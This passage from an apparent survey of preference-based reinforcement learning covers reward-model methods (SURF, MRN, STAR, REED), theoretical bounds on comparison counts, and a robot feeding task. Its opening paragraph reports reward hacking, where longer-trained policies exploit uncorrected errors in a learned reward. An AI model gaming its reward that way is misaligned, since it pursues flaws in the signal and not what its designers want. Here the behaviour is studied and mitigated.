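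This failure can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a flawed initial reward, and new policies trained on the repaired reward were near-optimal in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic simulations. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the original had. Longer training gives the policy more time to find uncorrected errors in the reward.

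### Letting the reward model label its own clips

SURF extends PEBBLE with two ways of getting more training data from the same answers, pseudo-labelling and cropping. In pseudo-labelling, the program draws pairs of clips that the teacher has not judged and treats the reward model's prediction as a label if the model gives one clip a probability above a threshold $\tau$ of being preferred. In cropping, the program cuts a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps out of each 60-step clip and keeps the label, on the assumption that a slightly shorter or shifted clip would get the same answer. Both clips in a pair are cut to the same length because the model compares total rewards. Each labelled pair has 1,441 possible crops, though they overlap heavily.

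For one labelled and one unlabelled pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[q > \tau]\,\log \tilde q$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's label. The model assigns probability $q$ to its more likely answer on the full clips and $\tilde q$ to the same answer on the cropped ones. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $q$ exceeds the threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task) and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-labels have weight $\lambda$, which was 1 in the main experiments.

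A pseudo-label contains no new information about what the teacher wants. If $q$ and $\tilde q$ are both 99.5%, the pseudo-label hardly changes the model, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is only 0.005. If $\tilde q$ is instead 80%, the derivative is 0.2, and training pulls the two predictions together. SURF therefore gets more out of the same labels by assuming that similar clips should get similar answers.

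The assumption can fail if the drawer opens only in the last five steps of a clip, because a crop may remove the opening but keep the label. A wrong pseudo-label is harder to notice, because it agrees with the model's existing error and reinforces it. The threshold offers limited protection against an overfitted model, since an average difference in predicted reward of 0.1 per step over 50 steps is enough to push its confidence above 99%. The program recomputes pseudo-labels as the model changes, and a real label that contradicts a confident prediction outweighs many pseudo-labels that confirm it. But in parts of the state space without real labels, nothing corrects the model's errors.

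The ablations fit this account. On the walker with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair instead of four also hurt it slightly, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled data.

SURF's most striking result is on the window-opening task, where it matched training on the true reward with 400 queries. The SURF paper compares this with the 2,500 queries that PEBBLE needed in its own paper. However, PEBBLE's robot-arm clips had 10 steps and SURF's had 60, so the teacher watched about the same amount of behaviour in both cases (50,000 steps for PEBBLE and 48,000 for SURF). In a fairer comparison, with 400 queries each, SURF still did far better than PEBBLE.

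Later results are mixed. SURF is still a standard baseline, for example in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). But when Bai and colleagues tested it, it averaged 43% of the score obtained with the true reward, while PEBBLE averaged 53%. It also did worse than PEBBLE when Cheng and colleagues tested both with some wrong labels, perhaps because a model that has fitted a wrong label can copy the error to many unlabelled pairs.

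### Judging the reward model by its critic

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, use each label twice. As usual, one use is to fit the reward model. The other is to test whether the reward model produces a critic that agrees with the teacher. To get a prediction from the critic, they replace each clip's total reward with the critic's value $Q_\theta$ for its first state and action:

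$$P_\theta[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s_0^1, a_0^1)}{\exp Q_\theta(s_0^0, a_0^0) + \exp Q_\theta(s_0^1, a_0^1)}$$

At intervals of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the program does the following:

1. It copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current learned rewards: $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta J_Q(\theta, \psi)$, where $J_Q$ is the critic's usual loss and $\alpha$ the learning rate.
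2. It uses the copy to predict the teacher's answers and measures the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\hat\theta)$.
3. It works out how a change in the reward model's weights $\psi$ would have changed the copy, and therefore this loss, and adjusts $\psi$ to reduce it.
4. It discards the copy and trains the real critic and the policy on the adjusted rewards.

This is called bi-level optimisation because one learning problem sits inside another. It aims to extract more from the same labels, but the teacher judged only 50 steps, while the critic estimates the return from the whole future. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward, about 60% of that return comes after the clip ends. The critic also assumes that the current policy chooses every action after the first. Suppose one clip starts far from the drawer and ends with it open, and another starts at the handle and ends in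 failure. The teacher prefers the first, but the critic may correctly assign a higher value to the start of the second.

With small label budgets, MRN outperformed PEBBLE and SURF, and its lead on the walker and door-opening tasks shrank as the number of labels rose from 100 to 2,000. There is weaker evidence that a better critic explains these results. The table gives the mean squared error of the critic's estimates over ten runs.

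| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Door open | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

MRN's improvements over PEBBLE are only about one and a half standard errors. An agent trained on the true reward (last column) still had an error of 0.45 on the door, so the learned reward can explain only a small part of PEBBLE's 0.52.

Liu, Bai and colleagues prove that the procedure converges under smoothness assumptions, but the reward it converges to may be wrong. They also acknowledge that MRN depends on label quality. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* raises the concern that the agent's own policy could bias the reward. If the critic is wrong about what happens after a clip, MRN may adjust a correct reward to compensate.

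### Smaller gaps and cautious values

STAR does not try to get more out of the labels. It limits the damage at two points in the loop.

At the reward model, it uses label smoothing, with a target of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1 for the chosen clip. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is then $p - (1-\varepsilon)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the teacher's choice. It reaches zero at

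$$d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best gap is 2.9, or about 0.06 per step for a 50-step clip. Without smoothing, the limits on the network would allow a gap of 100. Smoothing adds some bias, since the target gap is the same whether the chosen clip was slightly better or far better. Bai and colleagues found that larger values of $\varepsilon$ suited tasks with few labels, where overfitting is worst, and smaller values suited tasks with many.

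Earlier tests found little benefit from label smoothing, but they used it to counter wrong labels. Here the scripted teacher makes no mistakes, and smoothing only keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about behaviour that is rare in its training data.

At the critic, STAR trains an additional, conservative estimate $\hat Q$ that ignores actions missing from the replay buffer. When there are finitely many actions, the target is

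$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} \hat Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s')$ contains only the actions that the agent has tried in the next state $s'$. For robots with continuous actions, the method replaces the maximum with a soft version that lies between the average and the maximum over stored actions. The policy still maximises the ordinary critic, but it pays a penalty for straying from the actions that $\hat Q$ favours.

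Bai and colleagues prove, for finite problems, that the conservative estimate $\hat Q$ never exceeds the ordinary value and equals it once the agent has tried every action in every state. But both values use the learned reward. If the arm has already raised its elbow and the reward model overrates that, $\hat Q$ is too high as well. Reducing errors about tried actions still requires labels or smoothing, because the method only guards against guesses about untried ones.

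On the cheetah task, STAR's critic overestimated value by only 7%. Across six tasks, STAR averaged 94% of the score achieved by training with the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN. The ablation shows how much each part of STAR contributed, measured by return on the cheetah task and success rate on the robot arm tasks.

| Task (labels) | Neither | Smoothing only | Conservative critic only | Both |
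|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run (100) | 492 | 580 | 609 | 714 |
| Window open (100) | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweep into (4,000) | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

The conservative critic helped slightly more than smoothing on all three tasks, though each result comes from only five runs. The gains from smoothing suggest that the labels already contained much of the information needed and that overfitting had obscured it.

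The advantage was smaller in offline learning with real human labels. STAR led the best earlier method by about 3 points on both maze navigation and locomotion, and trailed it by about 2 on robot manipulation. The researchers also taught four new behaviours online, including a backflip and a high jump, using 50 human answers for each behaviour.

### Learning what actions do

An agent collects hundreds of thousands of steps that no teacher judges. These steps contain no information about preferences, but they record what each action leads to. REED, the dynamics-aware method, uses them to train the inner layers of the reward model.

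In REED, one part of the network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, $z$, and a simple predictor uses $z$ to predict a similar summary of the next state. This task needs no labels, so the program trains on every step in the replay buffer. A single linear layer then converts $z$ into a reward, and the program fits the model to the teacher's answers. Two actions that lead to similar outcomes tend to get similar values of $z$, so a label about one also affects the reward for the other. REED thus gets more from each label by using real observations, whereas SURF uses the reward model's own predictions.

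In simplified form, the contrastive version minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\hat y, y)/\kappa)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\kappa)}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted summary of the next state, $y$ is the actual one, and the $y_k$ are the candidates in the batch, including $y$. The cosine measures how similar two summaries are, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The model has to pick the right next state from the candidates. A simpler version just maximises $\cos(\hat y, y)$, which has a useless solution: give every state the same summary, and every prediction is perfect. Training often collapsed to this on robot-arm tasks, where successive states look much alike.

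The table compares the contrastive version with other methods over ten runs. Scores are fractions of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over the whole run, so learning faster also raises the score.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
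| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The REED paper's main claim is that 50 labels can be as effective as 500. This holds on the Quadruped, where REED scored 0.83 with 50 labels, but on the cheetah REED with 50 labels fell short of the 0.86 that PEBBLE scored with 500. On the robot arm, the gains were smaller, and SURF did about as well as REED at sweeping. REED can learn only from the transitions in the buffer, so it can't learn how a drawer moves if the arm has never moved one.

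A control experiment supports the explanation. When the walker learned from images with 50 labels, an extra training task based on altered images raised PEBBLE's score only from 5.5% to 5.6%, while contrastive REED raised it to 28%. With few labels, REED's rewards also changed less from one update to the next, which gives the critic a steadier target. New policies trained from scratch on REED's frozen reward models also did better than those trained on PEBBLE's.

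REED also performs better than the other methods when some labels are wrong. Averaged over four scripted teachers, two of which make mistakes, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.54 for SURF, 0.53 for PEBBLE and 0.50 for MRN. One would expect this if SURF and MRN reuse the teacher's errors along with the correct answers, whereas the transitions REED learns from contain no such errors.

### Caution against exploration

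Exploration bonuses steer the policy towards uncertain actions, and conservative methods steer it away from them. Suppose a robot arm can either pull a handle, with an estimated value of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, or make a familiar waving motion, with an estimated value of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An exploration bonus of half the standard deviation raises the values to 4 for pulling and 3.25 for waving, so the arm pulls the handle. A conservative method that subtracts half the standard deviation lowers them to 0 and 2.75, so the arm waves, and the teacher never sees what pulling the handle does.

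An overestimated reward does harm when labels can no longer correct it. While queries remain, the policy tries the overrated action and the teacher can reject a clip of it, which improves the reward model. The optimistic planner in *UBP2* relies on this correction. After the last query, the overestimate stays in the reward model, so caution makes more sense.

Exploration and pessimism are easy to separate in offline learning because the agent gathers no experience of its own. *OPRIDE* explores when it chooses which recorded clips to ask about, and is pessimistic when it trains the policy. It lowers the discount factor where the critic's estimates vary most, so that distant, uncertain rewards count for less. For example, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 would reduce the total discounted effect of a constant reward error of 0.01 per step from 1 to 0.1.

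An online agent's actions both earn reward and supply the next clips, so it cannot separate the two so neatly. Hu and colleagues avoid part of the conflict by concentrating labels and critic training on the agent's current behavior. STAR keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase before the first label and favors familiar actions only afterwards. It did well at sweeping, so this preference does not always prevent an arm from learning to handle objects. But Bai and colleagues did not test a task whose goal is missing from the early experience, where the preference would be most likely to keep the agent from finding the goal.

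## What theory proves about the number of comparisons needed

Proofs can address whether comparisons are an inherently poor way to learn and whether a better method could learn from a tenth as many, but only for teachers and agents that satisfy the proofs' assumptions. A benchmark can't answer either question because it only measures how many labels one method used on one task.

### What the proofs count

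In the usual theoretical setting, the agent runs two policies in each round, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t'$, and the teacher compares the two resulting trajectories. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V^{\pi_t} + V^{\pi_t'}\big) \Big]$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $V^*$ is the highest expected return any policy can achieve. If an agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Most theorems prove growth of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

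Query complexity is the number of answers needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Theorists count environment episodes separately, as sample complexity. The bounds omit constant factors and usually logarithms, so they show how the number of queries grows but can't be used to predict that a specific task, such as opening a drawer, will take 3,000.

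Coverage is how well the collected behaviour can separate one possible reward from another. Suppose the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the hand's distance from the handle and how far the drawer is open. The learner has to find the weights. If $x_i$ is the difference between the two trajectories' features in comparison $i$, a matrix like the one that Novoseller and colleagues use for posterior sampling records what the comparisons have covered:

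$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is small and positive. For two new trajectories whose features differ by $x$, the uncertainty about which is better is proportional to $\sqrt{x^{\top} V^{-1} x}$. For example, comparisons of trajectories that differ only in distance give no information about the weight on the open-drawer feature.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

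Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the comparisons, but not the other way round, so learning from comparisons might seem inherently harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it often isn't. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They place an interface between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which requests the reward of each trajectory as usual. The interface supplies one as follows:

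1. At the start, it runs a random policy once and stores the result as a reference trajectory, $\tau_0$. It also keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface computes $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ for every reward function in the set.
3. If the results all agree within a small tolerance, it returns one of them without a query.
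4. Otherwise, the teacher compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. If $\tau$ wins 73% of the time, for example, the difference is 1.
5. It returns that difference and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

With this interface, the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with the true reward. The number of queries is at most of the order of

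$$\frac{d_{\mathcal R}^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

The first quantity, $d_{\mathcal R}$, is the eluder dimension. It measures how often reward functions that agree on earlier trajectories can still disagree seriously on a new one. For a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, it is about $d$. The constant $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a reward gap into a probability of winning the comparison, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. The bound therefore depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the agent trains.

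The result assumes that the set of candidates includes the true reward and that the curve is known and never flat. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, or if the teacher never errs, the best policy can be impossible to identify. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the error-free scripted teacher used in most benchmarks.

The repeated questions are also a practical problem. The proof treats the answers as independent, but a person who sees the same two clips 100 times will probably give much the same answer each time. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt about a variant in which the teacher ranks many copies of the same two trajectories at once.

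The small overhead is also measured in episodes, not queries. In a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, where the teacher compares single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on queries is about 1,000 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants. Each of the 400 state-action combinations may need its own queries, because in a table of states an answer about one state reveals nothing about another. A modified algorithm in the same paper learns directly from the answers, without the interface. In one setting, its number of queries grows linearly with the reward's complexity instead of with the cube, but it also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

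These results assume that some reward function explains the teacher's choices. A person might instead prefer a gentle handover to a fast one, a fast one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a gentle one. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by looking for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. This policy may have to act randomly. If the preferences in the example are equally strong, it picks each of the three handovers with equal probability. When the teacher judges only the final state, Wang and colleagues find such a policy by running two copies of a learning algorithm against each other and rewarding the copy whose final state the teacher prefers.

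### How regret grows with the size of the problem

Novoseller and colleagues proved an early guarantee of this kind for their posterior sampling algorithm. Their analysis relates the regret in each round to the information the agent gains about the best policy. They show that regret eventually grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but the result is asymptotic, so it gives no bound on how many rounds this takes.

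Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove a bound for any number of rounds $T$. In their setting, the teacher scores a whole trajectory by $d$ features, which need not be sums over its steps. For example, a feature could be the overall smoothness of the movement. The best action may then depend on what the agent did earlier in the episode, which makes the proof harder. The bound grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, with further terms for learning an unknown environment.

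*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to environments and preferences that need not be linear or have finitely many states. In every episode, its algorithm fits a model of the environment and a model of the teacher, and keeps the policies that could still be the best. It then runs the two of these whose comparison is most uncertain. After $K$ episodes, its regret is on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ times a polynomial in the episode length and the complexity of the models. For linear models, the paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in that case.

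In these bounds, regret grows with the square root of time, as it does in the standard bounds for learning from numerical rewards. In theory, then, learning from comparisons changes only the factor in front of the square root, though that factor can be enormous.

### Why a wide range of rewards is so costly

The factor comes from saturation. Theorists write $\kappa$ for the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance that one trajectory beats another. If $R$ is the largest possible reward gap, then

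$$\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$$

At a gap of 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, and at a gap of 10 it is about 22,000. If each of 50 steps can earn a reward of up to 1, $\kappa$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The bound of Pacchiano and colleagues contains $\kappa$ as a factor. The bound in *Human-in-the-loop* doesn't show $\kappa$ explicitly, but its complexity measure can absorb it. For Bradley-Terry preferences, that measure grows with the square of the ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes of the curve. The query bound of Wang and colleagues grows as $\kappa^2$, because its $1/\alpha$ equals $\kappa$.

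*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that exp(R_max) scaling is a real problem, not just the result of a loose proof, and that it comes from comparing everything with a weak alternative. Suppose a reference answer is worth 0 and two better answers are worth 8 and 10. Against the reference, the answer worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the answer worth 10 about once in 22,000, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell which is better. In a direct comparison, the answer worth 10 wins 88% of the time, and a handful of labels would probably be enough. The interface of Wang, Liu and Jin has this weakness because it compares every trajectory with one from a random policy.

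The 2025 paper studies language models, where much of this theory is now applied. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and the teacher picks one. Many systems use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on these choices without a separate reward model. In 2024, Xie and colleagues introduced exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds a bonus that favours answers whose reward might be high. The number of comparisons in its guarantee still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and they left open whether any efficient algorithm could avoid this.

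SE-POPO, the 2025 algorithm, avoids it in two ways. It replaces the bonus for a possibly high reward with a bonus for a possibly high chance of beating the opponent. That chance can't exceed 100%, so a wildly optimistic guess about the reward adds little once the answer is almost certain to win. SE-POPO also replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. The first opponent is the initial language model.
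2. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the opponent writes the other. The teacher picks the better one, and the program updates the current model.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the program makes the trained model the new opponent and repeats the process.

The proof depends on converting lost comparisons into lost reward. If the current model's answer is at most 1 better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in the chance of winning. If the opponent is much weaker than that, the conversion fails, but training against it still produces a model that is better by at least a constant amount. After about $R$ replacements, the opponent is good enough for the conversion to work. The number of samples needed is then of the order of

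$$\frac{d\,R^7}{\epsilon^2}$$

This was the first bound of its kind without an exponential term, but the seventh power is also large. Ignoring constants, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only when $R$ is above about 21. At $R = 10$, $R^7$ is 10 million and $e^R$ is about 22,000. The theorem shows that the exponential term can be avoided in principle, but at moderate values of $R$ the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

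In those experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using another model as the teacher. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO's answers won 73.3% of comparisons, XPO's 73.0% and DPO's 72.4%. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the three methods scored 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1. These gains are small. The program used a shortened version of the bonus because the full one was too slow to compute.

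A separate test that varied the source of the second answer in each pair is more persuasive. The trained model kept improving when both answers came from the latest model, but when one came from the initial model, it learned to beat that model and then stopped improving.

### Exploring before the first label

The agent can also do all its exploring before the teacher answers anything, which is called reward-agnostic exploration. The agent collects trajectories whose features differ in every direction that could matter. The teacher then compares them, and the program fits a reward to the answers and computes a policy for it. If the trajectories cover those directions well enough, this works whatever the teacher wants.

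Zhan and colleagues proved a guarantee for such a scheme in 2024. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its bound for $S$ states and $A$ actions as

$$\frac{S^2 A\, d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The term with $S$ and $A$ comes from learning how the environment works, which needs no teacher. The other term gives the number of labels needed, which depends on the number of reward features and not on the number of states. A large environment therefore does not necessarily require many labels if the teacher cares about only a few of these features.

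Christiano and colleagues' agents failed when all the labels came at the beginning, which is consistent with the result because clips of an untrained agent give poor coverage. PEBBLE's pre-training is closer to the theoretical scheme, but it drives the agent toward new states, whereas the proof requires variety in the features of the reward.

Good coverage is also hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting the data to learn a full reward function in advance requires solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning. The method of Zhan and colleagues requires solving a maximisation problem over policies, and no efficient algorithm for this problem is known.

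### Random rewards and batches of questions

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace that maximisation with random draws. Their basic algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with an unknown list of weights $\theta$. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all the labels so far. Call the estimate $\hat\theta$.
2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$, with a covariance proportional to $V^{-1}$. The draws vary most along the directions that the comparisons have covered least.
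3. Train a policy for the drawn reward with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask the teacher which trajectory is better.

This resembles the posterior sampling of Novoseller and colleagues, but it doesn't need a model of the environment, and its guarantee holds after any number of rounds. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$. The proof shows that each draw has at least an 8.5% chance of being optimistic, meaning that it predicts at least as much improvement as the true reward would allow. Optimistic draws are therefore frequent enough to keep the agent from neglecting a good option for long. Drawing at random increases the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

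A second version centres the draws on zero instead of on $\hat\theta$. The agent then pursues random goals and may behave badly during training, but the policy it computes at the end is near-optimal. The labels don't affect how the agent explores, so in principle the teacher could answer every query after exploration ends.

The table compares the bounds on the number of queries needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. It omits constants, logarithms and the common factor $1/\epsilon^2$. The example has 10 features and a largest gap of 5.

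| Method | Growth in queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface of Wang and colleagues | $\kappa^2 d^3$ | 23 million |
| Exploration before labels (Zhan and colleagues) | $\kappa^2 d^2$ | 2.3 million |
| Random draws centred on zero | $\kappa d^3$ | 150,000 |

Asking for a label after every round would keep a person waiting while the agent trains, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also developed a version that asks for labels in batches. The agent collects unlabeled pairs of trajectories until the determinant of $V$, updated as if the teacher had judged every pair, has grown by a set factor, which was 2 in the experiments. The determinant measures the total information about the weights, and the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie shrinks as the determinant's square root grows. The number of batches increases only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With 10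 features, $\lambda$ close to 1 and feature totals of at most 10, a run of 1,000 rounds needs at most about 130 batches, and a run of a million rounds needs at most about 230.

The program then uses D-optimal design to choose which pairs in the batch to show the teacher. This statistical method for designing experiments looks for the set of measurements with the largest determinant. Finding the best set is hard, so the program repeatedly adds the pair that raises the determinant most. It stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if the teacher had judged every pair once.

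Suppose there are two features and $V$ starts as the identity matrix, with a determinant of 1. The batch has five pairs, each differing in only one feature. Three differ in the first feature, by 3, 1 and 1, and two differ in the second, by 3 and 1. Asking about all five would raise the determinant to 132.

| Query | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|
| Difference of 3 in the first feature | 10 |
| Difference of 3 in the second feature | 100 |
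| Difference of 3 in the first feature, again | 190 |

Three queries are enough, but one repeats an earlier question, so it helps only if the teacher's errors are independent. The criterion also does not account for saturation, since it favours pairs whose features differ greatly.

The batch version keeps the same regret bound up to a constant factor, but it is not guaranteed to save queries. This is because an earlier lower bound shows that, in the worst case, regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires a number of queries proportional to $T$.

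Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, using a scripted teacher and ten runs of each version. All versions did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. That agent used 4,915,200 reward values, while the preference-based agents used at most 150 comparisons. The version with optimal design needed the fewest. But the preference-based agents went through 30 rounds of 30 policy updates, or 900 in total, compared with 50 for the agent trained on the true reward, so the saving in labels came with far more training. Balancing a pole is also an easy test of exploration, since the agent has no separate object to find.

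### Why the guarantees do not cover a robot with neural networks

Many of these algorithms are optimistic: they choose the policy that would be best if the uncertain weights turned out as favourably as possible. Pacchiano and colleagues and *Human-in-the-loop* both rely on a form of optimism that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. With linear rewards, the agent would have to maximise

$$\hat V^{\pi} + \beta\, \lVert \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi') \rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

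Here $\hat V^{\pi}$ is the estimated return of policy $\pi$, and $\phi(\pi)$ lists its expected features. The second term is the uncertainty about how $\pi$ compares with another policy, $\pi'$, and $\beta$ is its weight. This term is convex, so its highest values lie at the extremes of the set of possible policies, where a step-by-step search can get stuck. These extremes are the policies that always take the same action in the same state, and with only 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion of them. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is intractable even when the environment is small and fully known.

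Random draws avoid this search, but they require a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward. Such algorithms exist for environments with finitely many states or with linear structure, but the algorithms used on robots, such as soft actor-critic, have no such guarantee. If a randomly drawn reward is 1 when a drawer is open and 0 otherwise, the theorem assumes that the algorithm will learn to open the drawer, even though no reward guides it to the handle. The interface of Wang and colleagues also leaves exploration to the underlying algorithm. These theorems bound the number of comparisons needed to learn what the teacher wants, but they assume that the exploration problem is already solved, and that problem is probably why drawer tasks need so many comparisons in practice.

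*UBP2* comes closest to a guarantee for a robot arm, because its authors prove a theorem about the same kind of planner that they test. After $N$ episodes with a planning horizon of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of the order of

$$H^3 \sqrt{N}\,\big(\Gamma_d^{3/2} + \Gamma_r^{3/2}\big) + e_N$$

$\Gamma_d$ is the most information that the agent's experience could provide about the environment's dynamics, and $\Gamma_r$ is the most it could provide about the reward. The last term, $e_N$, is the accumulated error of the value estimates. The theorem and the program differ in several ways.

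| In the theorem | In the program |
|---|---|
| Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a prediction and an error margin at every point | Ensembles of neural networks |
| A planner that always finds the best plan | A planner that refines a few hundred random action sequences |
| Value errors that accumulate more slowly than the episodes | A learned value network with no such guarantee |

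The most important assumption is that the error margins hold for every state and action at once, with high probability. The paper acknowledges that small ensembles of networks may not be calibrated in this way, and its experiments gave reason to doubt that they are. An appendix relaxes the assumption of a perfect planner.

Even if every assumption held, the bound could be too weak to be useful. The information terms depend on the kernel, a function that specifies how similar the predictions for similar inputs should be. With a standard kernel for very smooth functions and just four numbers describing the state and action, it takes more than $10^{26}$ episodes before the bound guarantees less regret than never learning, even ignoring the factor $H^3$. With the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the paper's condition for a useful bound is that the kernel's smoothness parameter exceeds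 the number of inputs. Common choices for that parameter are 1.5 and 2.5, but even the simplest task in the DeepMind Control Suite has four inputs. According to the paper, this condition may be stricter than necessary.

The theorem also doesn't measure feedback efficiency, because it counts episodes, not labels. Its formulas for the reward model assume that the agent directly observes noisy numerical rewards. The paper lists this as a limitation. Accounting for errors in learning from preferences would require stronger assumptions about the reward, such as the linear features that the other theorems use.

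## A robot that feeds a person, and the use of prior knowledge

In the theorems, the agent has to find useful behaviour by itself, but in practice the designer often knows some of what it should do. Anyone can tell a feeding robot where the food should go, but only the person being fed can say how fast the spoon should move. Liu and Chen therefore use a rough, hand-written reward to guide the robot to the task, and the teacher's choices to shape how the robot does it.

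### The feeding task

Their test comes from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), which simulates robots helping people with six daily activities. A Baxter robot holds a spoon of small spheres that represent food and must bring them to a seated person's mouth. The person's head starts at a random angle. By default, an episode lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time.

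The teacher is a program that uses a hidden reward to compare the robot's attempts. The table shows the weight that reward gives each aspect of the robot's behaviour, next to the simulator's weights.

| Aspect | Liu and Chen | Assistive Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mouth | 0.5 | – |
| Food delivered to the mouth | 0.5 | – |
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Force applied away from the mouth | 0.3 | 0.01 |
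| High force near the mouth | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Food spilled on the person | 2.5 | 1 |
| Speed of food entering the mouth | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the spoon starts 60 cm from the mouth. One robot never moves, so its distance penalty over 200 steps is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 200 = 60$. Another moves at a steady speed, reaches the mouth in 50 steps and stays there, for a distance penalty of 7.5, but it drops ten pieces of food on the person at a penalty of 2.5 each. The teacher prefers the second robot because its total penalty is only 32.5. When attempts differ this much in distance, the teacher's labels provide little information about spilling. They provide none about how fast food should enter the mouth until some food gets there, so poor exploration also wastes labels.

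Each query compares whole trajectories, which makes credit assignment harder. With the default episode length, one label covers 400 steps, four times as many as a pair of 50-step clips. A spill may take up only a few of those steps. The teacher could spot a spill in a short clip, but a clip of the approach would not show whether the food arrived.

Whole trajectories also take a long time to watch. Liu and Chen used 50,000 queries and don't give their episode length. If they kept the default, a person would need

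$$50{,}000 \times 2 \times 20 \text{ s} = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 556 \text{ hours}$$

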